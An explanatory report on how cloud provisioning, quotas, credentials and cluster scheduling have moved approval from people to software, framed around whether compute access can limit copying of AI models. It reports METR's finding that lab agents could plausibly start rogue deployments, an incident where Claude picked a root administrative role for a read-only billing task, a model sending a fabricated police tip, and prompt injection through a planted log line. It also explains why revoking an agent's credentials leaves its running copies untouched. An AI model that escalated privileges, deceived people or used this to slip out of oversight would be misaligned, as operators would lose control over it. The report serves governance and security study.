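# Automation of cloud provisioning and data-center operations, and what becomes of human approval

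## The steps between a request and a running machine

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure owns the buildings, machines and cables, and customers pay for what they use, often by the second. A workload is any program or job that customers run, such as a website, a payroll calculation, the training of an AI model or a running copy of that model. Provisioning means obtaining machines, storage and network for a workload and preparing them for use. Data-center operations is the work that comes after, such as placing jobs on machines, adding capacity when demand rises and repairing what breaks.

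People once did most of this work by hand, and several had to agree before a machine could run. A manager approved the cost, an administrator opened an account, and an engineer installed the server. Software now makes most of these decisions. Increasingly, the requests also come from AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line to carry out multi-step tasks.

This matters for AI because a copy of an AI system needs a computer to run on. The term AI reproduction covers starting more running copies of an AI system, whether people, ordinary software or the system itself starts them. Whoever decides what runs on a computer could limit that copying, which is why some proposals for governing AI treat computing power as a checkpoint. But software now makes most of these decisions, which raises the question of how much control remains when one program makes the request and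 another grants it.

### The size of the request

Suppose someone requests one running copy of Llama 3 70B, a model whose weights Meta allows people to download. The weights, or parameters, are the 70 billion numbers that training produced. To run at normal speed, the model needs all of them in the fast memory of accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models use (usually graphics processors, or GPUs). At two bytes each, the usual format, the weights take up 140 GB, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026). NVIDIA's H100, a common data-center accelerator, has 80 GB, so the copy needs at least two. Rounding the weights to half a byte each shrinks them to 35 GB, which fits on one H100, but Harvard Edge estimates that this reduces accuracy by roughly 2–5%.

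Besides the memory for its weights, a model needs memory while it answers for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text processed so far. NVIDIA's *Accelerate Large-Scale LLM Inference and KV Cache Offload with CPU-GPU Memory Sharing* puts this cache at about 40 GB for one user with a text of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the figure grows in proportion to the number of users. With one such user, the two-byte version would need 180 GB (140 for the weights and 40 for the cache), more than the 160 GB on two H100s. The half-byte version would need about 75 GB and just fit on one. So the same model can mean an order for one accelerator or for three or more, depending on how its operator compresses it and how many people it serves. Even the larger order is small for a cloud provider.

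### From account to physical machine

Suppose that a customer wants to run this copy on machines from AWS, whose documentation lists the possible refusals one by one.

The first step is opening an account, which requires a name, a way to pay and acceptance of the terms of service. The provider can refuse to open an account or close it later. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, which would require the provider to establish who its customer is, would also happen at this step. Opening an account used to take a person at a keyboard. On 30 April, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and carries their traffic, announced that AI agents can now do it for their users. The payments company Stripe vouches for the identity of a signed-in user, Cloudflare creates the account, and the agent receives a token that lets it put software online. The user must still accept the terms of service, and Stripe by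 default limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider. The launch demonstration put a web application and a domain name online but did not involve renting accelerators.

Next the customer needs a credential, which is a secret, a key or a signed token used to prove to a system who or what is making a request. When the holder is a program, engineers use the term machine identity. The access-control system compares the credential with a list of permitted actions and can refuse anything not on it. On EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, a caller without permission to launch one receives the message "You are not authorized to perform this operation", according to AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues*. The caller may also need a separate permission to pass a role, which is a set of permissions, to the new machine. The check confirms that the credential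 is genuine and carries the right permissions, but not that its rightful owner is using it.

Besides a valid credential, a request needs enough quota, the limit that a provider or an employer sets on how much an account or team may use at once. AWS measures quota in virtual processors (vCPUs), even for machines that customers rent for their accelerators. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for the company's European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default of five vCPUs for standard machines and zero for the P and G families, which carry GPUs. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists the same zero for spot machines, the spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount and can take back. An account with the default quotas therefore cannot start any GPU machine until a person or an automated system raises them. One large P machine, the p6-b200.48xlarge, counts as 192 vCPUs.

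Small quota increases usually go through automatically, according to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, while larger ones go to the support department, which can approve them, deny them or grant a part. Of all the steps on AWS's side, this is the one where it most plainly keeps a person. But quotas can also rise without that person, because AWS raises them by itself as an account's usage grows, and a customer can switch on a feature that files the requests. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, written for its regions in China, software submits a request when usage passes a threshold, and other software decides on it without opening a support case. A refusal reads "NOT_APPROVED" and gives no reasons. The customer can then apply by hand and may succeed, because support engineers can weigh circumstances that the automatic criteria leave out.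 AWS's design advice for customers, *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, recommends careful testing of any automation that requests increases, since it could fall into a "growth feedback loop".

Once the quota is in place, the customer sends the provisioning call, a short message that requests an instance, which is one rented virtual machine. Often the customer's software sends the call automatically. This may be an infrastructure-as-code tool, which creates machines and networks from descriptions that engineers write in text files, or an autoscaler, which starts and stops copies of a service as demand changes. Nobody at the provider has to read the call. NIST, the US standards institute, includes this in its definition of cloud computing, which says the customer obtains capacity "without requiring human interaction with each service provider".

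The call can fail because no machine is free. Google Cloud tells its customers that a quota is a maximum, not a guarantee of supply. The call can also fail because of policy-as-code, which means machine-readable rules that a system checks against every request before the request takes effect. On AWS, for example, programs on an instance can read its settings from a service at an internal address, and an organization can require the newer, safer version of that service in all its accounts. Any launch that asks for the old version then fails, regardless of who sends it or why, until someone with authority over the account changes the setting.

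On a cluster that many teams share, such as an AI company's own, a job joins a queue even when the machines are already in place. A scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machine and when, looks for a machine with enough free accelerators. It can hold the job back because no machine has room, the team has used up its share, or more urgent work is ahead. If the job waits forever, the effect is the same as a refusal, although nobody issued one. A customer who rents a whole instance for one model mostly skips this step.

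The next step is deployment, which means putting the software and the weights on the machine and starting them. Companies usually do this through a deployment pipeline, an automated sequence of builds, tests and releases that puts a change into live use. A failed test or a colleague who withholds approval can stop the change there. A lone customer has no pipeline but still has to get the weights. Under NVIDIA's instructions for Llama 3 70B, the customer first requests access on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the model, and gets a download token once that request succeeds. If a model's owner keeps the weights secret, getting them is far harder than getting past any quota.

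The last possible obstacle is the physical machine, which can run out of memory. NVIDIA gives an example using a GH200, a module that joins an accelerator with 96 GB of memory to an ordinary processor with another 480 GB. Loading the two-byte version of the model failed with an out-of-memory error. After a few extra lines of code let the accelerator also use the processor's memory, the same command worked. Once the model is running, the data center's operator can still shut the machine down or cut its power. Whether anyone would see a reason to do so depends on who is monitoring it, which may be an operations agent, an AI system that investigates faults in live infrastructure and proposes or makes changes to it.

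### Approving one action, approving a class of actions, watching afterwards

People can control this chain at three different moments, but they tend to blur them by calling them all "approval". One is a human approval step, or sign-off, where nothing proceeds until a named person agrees to the particular request, as when a support engineer rules on a large quota increase. Engineers call this having a human in the loop.

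A person can also approve a whole class of actions in advance. Stripe's limit of $100 a month works this way, as do permissions, default quotas and rules that forbid outdated settings. Somebody made the decision once, perhaps years ago, and software has since applied it to requests that person never saw. A person can also review an action after it happens, by reading the log or receiving an alert, but can then at best reverse it. AWS's automatic quota feature partly belongs here, because it notifies the customer of the result after the software has decided. A human on the loop sets limits in advance and watches what the system does, but does not approve each action.

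*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes how the human role changes across five generations of running a cloud provider's network. In manual operation, people investigate faults and carry out the repairs. With scripts, they still choose what to run and when. With fixed rules, software acts on its own in the cases the rules cover, and people handle the exceptions. When AI models start to give advice, people decide on each recommendation. Under full autonomy, people audit the system and set policy. The sequence is the scheme of one Microsoft Azure engineer, not a survey of the industry. In it, sign-off on each action largely disappears under fixed rules, returns when a less predictable AI system starts making proposals, and disappears again once the organization trusts that system.

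Malik also describes how each arrangement typically fails. When people must judge every recommendation, too many recommendations or false alarms lead them to ignore the system. When the AI system acts within limits, its actions can drift beyond what anyone has tested, which Malik calls "authority creep".

### Three questions to ask at every step

Discussions of human oversight often treat three separate questions as one. For example, a support engineer may read every large quota request carefully, but the customer may still rent the same accelerators from a competitor that afternoon.

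A provider's documentation will often show whether a person is involved at a given step, though seldom with a simple yes or no. AWS involves a person in large quota increases but not small ones. In Cloudflare's arrangement, a person must accept the terms and may or may not approve the rest.

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that a reviewer, human or automatic, refuses. It has to be compared with the share of harmless requests refused, since a reviewer who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%. If the two shares are nearly equal, the reviewer's decisions carry almost no information about harm. If both are also low, the review is a rubber stamp that lets most requests through, harmful or not. Measured catch rates can be very low. In an Anthropic test relayed by the programmer Simon Willison, 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

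Some refusals only delay a workload. When AWS has no free capacity, it suggests that the customer wait a few minutes, try another type of machine, or split a request for 15 instances into 15 requests for one. A program can do all of this in a loop. AWS's quotas apply per account and per region, so reaching the limit in one doesn't restrict the others. An operator who cannot get two accelerators can compress the model and ask for one. Other refusals stop the workload, such as withholding the model's weights, without which there is nothing to run on any provider's machines.

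The question is harder when the workload already runs inside the company. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, METR's term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. The four companies took part voluntarily, could have withdrawn without public notice and decided which of their non-public information METR could publish, so the finding depends partly on what they were willing to disclose. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments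 to increase substantially within months.

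## Self-service cloud provisioning

Before companies could rent servers by the hour, an engineer who needed one filed a ticket, which is a numbered request in the IT department's queue. A manager then signed a purchase order, and everyone waited for delivery. The signature made sense because the company would own the hardware for years. The company also had to guess how much hardware it would need. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*, the 2006 blog post by Jeff Barr that launched the service, describes how companies that bought too many servers left them idle, while those that bought too few showed visitors a "site too busy" message. Datamation reported that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told a conference that a typical web start-up spent as much as 70% of its energy on back-end matters such as buying servers and negotiating internet contracts. That figure is best treated as a sales claim,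 since Bezos was selling the alternative.

Purchase orders existed to control spending and were not designed as a safety check. But they required a person to approve each machine, and that person could ask what the machine was for.

### From purchase order to API call

EC2 replaced the purchase order with an API call. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that one program can send to another. According to kinlane's *History of APIs* (2011), EC2 had no web interface for its first three years, so customers had to use software to order a machine. Each machine cost 10 cents an hour at launch. One early user planned to analyse brain scans on 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks. Running 20 machines for two hours would have cost $4, less than it would cost a company to process a purchase order.

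AWS limited access at first because it was short of machines. It gave out early places in order of arrival and put everyone else on a waiting list. Barr wrote in *Additional EC2 Beta Spots Now Open* that when AWS cleared the list, it admitted everyone who had a valid payment method and access to S3, its storage service. He mentioned no other condition. Each account could run up to 20 virtual servers, "or more by special arrangement". So from the start, AWS staff decided whether a customer could exceed the limit, and software provisioned the servers within it.

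NIST Special Publication 800-145 (2011) lists this arrangement first among the five essential characteristics of cloud computing, calling it "on-demand self-service". NIST wrote the definition to help people compare services, and nobody has to follow it. It also covers only the provider's staff, so a customer can still require its own engineers to file tickets before they call the API. Many of the approvals that providers eliminated could in principle continue within the customer's organization, but the customer has to set them up, and EC2 works without them.

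### What happens inside the call

The RunInstances call starts machines on EC2. The caller specifies a disk image (a copy of an operating system with its software), a machine type and how many machines to start, and AWS uses defaults for most other settings. The checks below are in logical order.

AWS first checks who is calling. The request carries a signature made with the caller's credential, and AWS rejects the request if the signature is malformed, the credential is unknown or the request arrives more than 15 minutes after its date stamp. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* also lists errors for requests refused because AWS is still verifying the account or the credit card, or has blocked the account.

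AWS users and roles cannot create anything on EC2 until someone in the customer's organization explicitly grants them permission. If a caller marks a request as a dry run, AWS reports whether the caller has permission but does not start a machine.

AWS checks a request against the quota by adding the vCPUs requested to those already in use. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* states that the request fails if the total would exceed the quota. Stopped machines do not count towards the quota.

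The system then looks for free hardware and refuses the request if there isn't enough. EC2 has done this almost since it launched. The list of errors for its 2007 version, which Murty reproduces in *Programming Amazon Web Services* (2008), includes one for too few available instances to meet the caller's minimum.

If a request passes all of this, the machines start, and the customer can use them once their status changes to "running". AWS limits how fast an account can send requests, but it does not treat large orders as unusual. AWS's *RunInstances* recommends sending five requests for 100 instances each instead of one request for 500 to get the machines faster.

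AWS starts billing when a machine starts running and stops when the machine stops. In 2006 it charged by the clock hour. It now charges by the second, with a minimum of 60 seconds.

Software can do all of these checks in moments because each compares the request with something AWS already has on record. None of them depends on what the machine will do. A customer can come closest to checking a machine's purpose by requiring every new machine in its accounts to carry certain labels, such as a project name. But the caller writes the labels, so a false one will also pass.

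### One file, thousands of machines

An engineer who needs many machines rarely writes these API calls by hand and instead describes the machines in an infrastructure-as-code file. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that tools such as Terraform and Pulumi compare this description with their record of what is running, plan the changes needed to match it, and schedule the necessary API calls. Terraform also identifies which changes depend on one another so that it can make the independent ones in parallel.

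Suppose the file describes three identical machines, and an engineer changes the 3 to 3,000. A colleague approves the change, and the tool starts requesting the 2,997 missing machines. If the company follows good practice, the colleague has seen a plan that includes the number of machines to add, and a mistake of this size should stand out. Still, one human approval of a one-line change covers all 2,997 machines. The company can also reuse the file in another region next month, or let an autoscaler choose the number of machines, in which case nobody approves the number.

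The quota is then the main obstacle. If each machine has eight vCPUs, as in AWS's example of a mid-range machine, 3,000 machines need a quota of 24,000 vCPUs. The tool may hit the limit only after it has started, and some of the machines may already be running by then. Li and colleagues point out that today's tools submit their operations and rely on the provider to reject the invalid ones, so errors come late and their causes can be hard to identify. AI agents now work through the same tools and receive the same errors.

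### Default quotas

AWS has made its default quotas much stricter. An undated post by the software company Cloudsoft lists the defaults that AWS documented for new accounts at the time. The current figures are again those for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, and other regions may differ. However, a customer on AWS's forum, in *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*, reported the same limit of five vCPUs for standard machines.

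| Type of machine | Earlier default (vCPUs) | Current default (vCPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,152 | 5 |
| P (large GPU machines) | 128 | 0 |
| G (smaller GPU machines) | 128 | 0 |
| F (reprogrammable chips) | 128 | 0 |
| Trn and Inf (AWS's own AI chips) | not in Cloudsoft's list | 0 |

A new customer could start 144 of the eight-vCPU machines under the earlier default but cannot start even one under the current default. A recently created or little-used account may get less than the default. Low quotas protect the provider from unpaid bills and limit what a thief can run on a hijacked account. Google Cloud says they also prevent unforeseen spikes in usage from affecting other customers.

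Google Cloud can apply two quotas to the same GPU. For its confidential machines with H100s, for example, a customer needs a quota for that model in the region and a global quota for GPUs of all types. In a post on Google's forum, *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a user who wanted one small GPU to train a Korean speech model, and expected to spend between $35 and $140 a month, reported a global quota of zero. On the website, the user could only enter a new value "between 0 and 0", and software rejected a request sent from the command line. This is one person's account, but it shows that removing people from a decision does not always make approval easier.

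### How far software approves the increases

AWS has been handing decisions on quota increases to software. Until February 2025, its support staff reviewed each request to raise certain quotas for its database service, DynamoDB. According to AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB now supports auto-approval of quota adjustments* (2025), customers now get approval automatically within minutes. In November, AWS (2025) announced that its quota monitor, which had only sent warnings, could also request increases automatically if customers turn on that option. The monitor files a request when usage passes 80% of the quota and can file another at 95%.

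The feature works only for quotas that AWS has opened to automatic approval, which can vary by account and region. For other quotas, the customer has to file a request. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* states that such manual requests go to AWS Support "with human review". This is hard to reconcile with the automatic approval of small increases, or with the DynamoDB change, which applies to requests that customers file themselves. "Manual" seems to describe how the customer files the request more reliably than how AWS decides it. Even the filing doesn't require a person, because any program with the right permission can submit the request through an AWS command.

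Accelerators are a partial exception because their quota starts at zero. An account with no quota has no usage for software to respond to, so the first accelerator presumably always requires an explicit request. A small customer is probably most likely to deal with a person at AWS when making this request, and that person may take a couple of days to respond. After that, quotas can rise with use.

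AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* also advises customers to create their own "provisioning and approval workflow" for quota changes, with a procedure for when AWS refuses a request or grants only part of it. Following this advice puts a person back into the process, but that person works for the customer, which wants the machines.

### Large reservations and scarce accelerators

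Very large orders usually require negotiation, because no provider keeps thousands of connected accelerators idle. In December 2023, Heim and Egan advised the US government on controlling access to rented chips in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They wrote that anyone who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider. The largest customers deal with sales engineers, and the provider often designs a cluster for each of them. Orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars also bring closer checks on the buyer. Their example was a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a US executive order of that year. Completing it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million at $5 per accelerator-hour.

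The figure of 512 is nearly three years old, and self-service has since expanded to reservations. In 2023 AWS introduced Capacity Blocks, which let customers reserve GPU machines for a future date and a fixed period. According to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2*, since November 2024 AWS has been able to provision these within minutes, for periods of up to six months, which leaves little time for a salesperson to consider the order. The threshold for negotiation may therefore be higher today than Heim and Egan found.

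Scarcity was part of the reason for the negotiations. It still limits what customers can get and can delay a request that has passed every other check. But a shortage affects harmless and harmful requests alike, and it eases whenever the provider installs more machines or another customer leaves.

No one at the provider is involved when a customer rents a few ordinary machines, except sometimes at sign-up. The first accelerator requires a request, which a person may or may not read. A customer with a payment record can then get many more, potentially up to several hundred, through quotas that rise with use and through self-service reservations. Only orders for large connected clusters reliably reach a person.

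Self-service provisioning matters more for copying a model than for training one. A large training run needs its accelerators tightly connected, so the developer cannot easily split the order into small pieces. Copies of a finished model do not need to be near each other, and Heim and Egan note that an operator can easily spread them over several data centers. Llama 3 70B needs at least two H100s per copy at two bytes per weight, so 512 accelerators are enough for 256 copies. An operator who compressed the weights to half a byte each could run 512 copies, one per accelerator. An order of 512 accelerators is below the size at which Heim and Egan expected anyone to negotiate, and the operator could also order the machines a few at a time.

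## Credentials and machine identities

Even an order for one or two accelerators needs a valid credential. AWS uses it to identify the account to bill, the permissions that apply and the quota to count against, and starts the machines if all three allow the order. So the decision that matters is often made when someone issues the credential. An administrator who lets a program launch GPU machines in an account with a quota of 100 has in effect approved 100 machines. The program can start them at any hour and for any purpose until someone withdraws the permission or lowers the quota.

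### Keys that do not expire

The simplest credential for a program is an API key, a long string of characters that the program sends with every call to identify itself. A key usually works until someone disables it, which may not happen for years. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post about AI agents, points out that any person or service that obtains such a key can call the API, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Thieves who find one can rent machines at the owner's expense, often to mine cryptocurrency.

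Engineers have known about the weaknesses of long-lived keys for decades. But giving an agent one is often the fastest way to get it working, and NIST warns that companies are returning to these keys in their hurry to try agents.

### How a program obtains a short-lived token

Instead of storing a key, a program can get temporary credentials by proving where it is running. Suppose a company runs Llama 3 70B on Kubernetes, software that places programs on a group of machines (a cluster) and keeps them running. The program needs to fetch the model's weights from storage at AWS. One common arrangement works as follows:

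1. Kubernetes assigns the program to a machine. The Kubernetes software on that machine then asks the cluster's control server for a token on the program's behalf.
2. The control server checks its records to confirm that this program belongs on this machine. The program needs no password.
3. The control server issues a signed token, which contains the program's service account (the Kubernetes term for a machine identity), the service that should accept the token, and an expiry time.
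4. The program sends the token to AWS's identity service and requests a role. AWS verifies the signature with the cluster's public key and looks for the service account in the role's trust policy, which lists who may use the role. If it is there, AWS returns temporary credentials, which last an hour by default.
5. The program signs each call with these credentials, and AWS compares the call with the role's permissions. Before the hour is up, the program repeats the exchange.

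Engineers call the fourth step role assumption. They call the wider arrangement workload identity federation, because AWS accepts an identity issued by another system and need not share a secret with the program. Podala Narasimha (2026) explains in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that Microsoft and Google offer equivalents. He prefers these arrangements to fixed keys partly because the provider's log then shows which workload made each call.

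SPIFFE, an open framework, does a similar job across several clusters and providers. SPIRE, software that implements it, runs a small program on every machine. This program inspects a workload, for example to see which container it runs in, and compares the result with entries an administrator registered. If they match, the workload receives a certificate or token that other programs can verify. SPIFFE establishes only which workload is calling, so another system has to decide what that workload may do.

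People take part in this process only beforehand, when they write the trust policy and the role's permissions. If the policy lists a whole cluster instead of the one service account that needs the role, every program in the cluster can assume it. A short token lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it hardly restricts the program it was issued to, which can renew its credentials every hour for as long as it runs.

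A program's location also doesn't reveal what the program will do. With ordinary software, a colleague can at least read the code. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its instructions and everything it reads during a task, as Podala Narasimha points out. An attacker could plant an instruction in a log file, and an agent that reads the file might carry it out with its own valid credentials, passing every check in the list above. Narasimha therefore assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, and looks for safeguards that would still work. His paper proposes a design but reports no measurements of how well it works.

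### How many machine identities there are

Most counts of machine identities come from companies that sell software for managing or securing them. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reports an average of 109 machine identities for every human one, based on a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne in March and April. A year earlier, CyberArk, which Palo Alto Networks has since bought, reported a ratio of 82 to 1 from a survey of 2,600, according to CloudTweaks' *Legacy IAM was built for humans* (2025).

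Machine identities per human rose from 82 to 109, but the breakdown of the newer figure is hard to believe. Palo Alto Networks includes 79 AI agents per human in the 109, which leaves only 30 machine identities of all other kinds. Unless at least 52 of the 82 were already agents, the number of other machine identities per human would have fallen within a year, even though respondents expect machine identities to multiply faster than human ones. At the reported ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agents. More than a third of the respondents were top executives, who were probably estimating, and some may have counted every copy of an assistant as an agent.

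Other counts differ even more. BetaNews' *Machine identities outnumber humans 40,000 to one* (2025) reports that Sysdig, a cloud security company, found 40,000 machine identities per human. ManageEngine, which sells IT management software, surveyed 515 identity and security leaders in the United States and Canada, according to Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*. It found that ratios commonly exceed 100 to 1 and approach 500 to 1 in some sectors, CIO Influence reports. ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* attributes the same ratios to another vendor, Obsidian Security, so the two findings may not be independent. The companies presumably count different things. A manager answering a survey may think of registered accounts, while a tool that scans clusters may include service accounts that exist for a few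 minutes. The only consistent finding is that machine identities far outnumber people.

It is even less clear how many of these identities have more permissions than they need. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 96% of respondents reported that human identities have access far beyond what their roles require. The closest figure for machines is that 56% of organizations cannot effectively enforce continuous least privilege for service accounts. Least privilege is the rule that each identity gets only the permissions its task requires. Respondents also said that on average 40% of machine identities can reach the organization's data, but many of them may need that access.

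In the same survey, 54% of top executives believed their organization was completely effective at enforcing least privilege, while 61% of practitioners disagreed. Only 15% of respondents defined a "privileged identity" as any machine identity with access to sensitive data. Nearly all the others chose a definition that covers only people, so a program with wide access may be supervised less closely than an administrator.

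### Whose identity an agent uses

A company can let an agent act under the login and permissions of the person using it, or give the agent its own identity.

Having an agent act as the user takes the least work, especially when the agent runs on the user's own computer. The agent can then do whatever that person can do, and the logs record the person as having done it. NIST warns that this makes it hard to prove later who took an action. Acting as the user also gives the agent permissions that someone chose for a human. A person may use only a few of them, but an agent can quickly try many routes to a goal and may find forgotten credentials along the way. Some agents can also ask the user for more information mid-task, which creates another risk because the agent could ask for a password.

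Giving the agent its own identity makes the logs clearer but can create what security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Suppose a company lets one agent read every database because different teams need different ones. An intern without access to the payroll database asks the agent to summarize it. The query succeeds because the agent's own credential permits it.

Delegation combines the user's identity with the agent's. Using a standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a gateway can swap the user's token for a narrower one that identifies both. The database then allows only what both may do. If an intern may read only the sales database, an agent working for the intern can read no other. Podala Narasimha recommends this method, but it works only if every tool checks both identities. Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. NIST mentions an emerging specification,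 Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry the limits along such a chain.

The large cloud providers have started to sell identity systems for agents. In May 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which registers agents in the directory that companies already use for staff and applications. That July, AWS previewed Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents that includes an identity service. Google Cloud can also give agents on its platform their own identities, based on SPIFFE. When a person registers an agent, they can decide what it may do. But software can also register agents, and a company that lets it register every new agent has approved them all in advance.

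NIST is still working out how AI agents should be identified and authorized. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked industry how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Their questions included how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's so that the human can approve its actions. The project starts with agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which is a large gap for a cloud provider because its customers' agents come from outside.

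The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles based partly on those responses. Under the principles, each agent should have a distinct identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans to test the principles in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide.

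### The billing-access case

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which someone asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control at the root of the account. An automatic checker blocked the action because the role did not match the request.

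Someone with read-only billing access can see what the company spends, while full administrative control would normally let them start machines, request more quota, create credentials and loosen the rules for other users. Nobody had asked for a machine, but granting the administrative role would have approved in advance every machine its holder later chose to start, up to the quota.

The cloud's access check might not have stopped this grant, because it takes no account of the task behind a call. If Claude was using the credentials of an engineer allowed to grant administrative roles, the call would have passed. Anthropic does not say whose credentials Claude had, so the check might equally have refused it. An organization-wide limit on permissions could also have blocked the grant, whoever requested it.

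Anthropic does not explain why Claude chose that role either. Human engineers are also tempted to use broad roles, because a narrow one often lacks a permission the task turns out to need. Anthropic picked the incident to illustrate the benefits of its checker, and a single case is not enough to estimate how often agents overreach in this way.

### Revocation as an off-switch

Taking away a program's credentials should stop it if it needs them to do anything. This is fairly simple with a long-lived key. An administrator disables the key, and the provider refuses further calls once the change has spread through its systems.

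A signed token is harder to cancel. The service that receives it can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so the token may keep working until it expires. AWS's temporary credentials last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, depending on the customer's settings. An administrator can make them useless sooner by removing the role's permissions, because AWS checks every call against the role's current permissions. AWS can also block all sessions that began before a chosen time. But a program that still appears in the trust policy can start a new session, so the administrator has to change that policy as well.

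Revoking access can also cut off programs and people unintentionally. If twenty programs share a role, removing its permissions stops all twenty. If an agent acts under its user's login, disabling the login locks out the user too. An administrator worried about interrupting a live service may hesitate to revoke access, which is a practical reason to give each agent its own identity.

Many organizations seem unready to revoke credentials quickly. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 91% of respondents believed they could rapidly contain a compromised agent, but fewer than half of organizations applied credential revocation to their agents. Only 41% listed revoking tokens, keys or certificates in their incident procedures, while 51% listed resetting passwords or replacing credentials. A new password does not necessarily cancel a token that a program already holds. Respondents estimated that working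 across separate identity tools adds an average of 12 hours to an incident. The company's investigators found that the fastest intruders start removing data within 72 minutes.

None of this starts until someone notices a problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a case in which one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic says nobody detected it for 72 days. A program that renews its credentials every hour could renew them more than 1,700 times in that period.

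On 16 October, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents. These include building ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A criticism in the TechRadar article is that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not identities and tokens. The systems that receive an agent's calls log which identity made each call, and the agent does not write those logs.

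Revoking a credential, even immediately, stops only future calls made with it. Suppose an agent has used its credential to start 50 copies of Llama 3 70B on rented machines. Revoking the credential prevents a 51st, but the 50 keep running, because a model already in memory can answer without calling the cloud provider. If the agent also told an autoscaler to maintain 50 copies, the autoscaler will use its own identity to replace any that fail. An administrator has to change that setting, find the machines and shut them down. Any new keys the agent created for other identities may also still work. If the agent copied the weights to another provider, the administrator cannot reach those copies.

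## Scheduling, scaling and running the data center

To stop those 50 copies of Llama 3 70B, an administrator has to deal with the software that placed them on machines and keeps them running. On a cluster that thousands of people share, a scheduler also decides whether a new copy gets a machine at all, and may make many such decisions a second.

### How a scheduler chooses

Google's scheduler is part of Borg, a system that almost every Google service runs on, according to *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data* (Wilkes, 2020). Borg also manages the machines behind Google's cloud products, so a virtual machine that a customer rents from Google is a job in Borg.

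*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how each Borg system runs jobs on a cell, a group of typically about 10,000 machines. Google's developers submit jobs with a command-line tool, but other jobs and monitoring systems can submit them too. The submission specifies a program, the number of copies to run (Borg calls each copy a task), the processors and memory each copy needs, and a whole-number priority.

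Borg first compares the job with its owner's quota, which applies to one priority level and one period, for example 20 tebibytes of memory at production priority until the end of July. Borg immediately rejects a job that exceeds the quota. A job that passes joins a queue, which the scheduler works through from the highest priority to the lowest. Among jobs of equal priority, the scheduler rotates among users so that one large job doesn't hold up other users.

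To place each task, the scheduler then filters out machines that have the wrong type of processor or too little room. It counts space occupied by lower-priority tasks as available, because Borg can evict them. It scores the remaining machines, favoring those that already hold the program's files, would need few evictions, or draw power from a different source than the job's other copies. If the chosen machine is still too full, Borg kills tasks there, lowest priority first, until the new one fits. The evicted tasks go back into the queue. In 2015 the median time from submission to a running task was about 25 seconds, most of it spent installing files.

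Suppose a machine has eight accelerators. A live service uses two, and three low-priority experiments use two each. Someone submits another production-priority copy of Llama 3 70B, which also needs two. The scheduler counts the six accelerators running experiments as available, so it kills one experiment and starts the copy. The researcher who loses the experiment has no say. The scheduler may warn the experiment first so that it can save its work, but Verma and colleagues report that such warnings arrive only about 80% of the time.

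Other schedulers work in much the same way. Kubernetes also filters and scores machines, then records its choice in a step called binding. If no machine is suitable, the pod (the unit Kubernetes schedules, usually one copy of a program) waits. Slurm, which many research clusters and supercomputers use, also orders its queue by priority. Administrators can assign each group a share of the cluster, and a group that has recently used more than its share moves back in the queue.

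### What people decide beforehand

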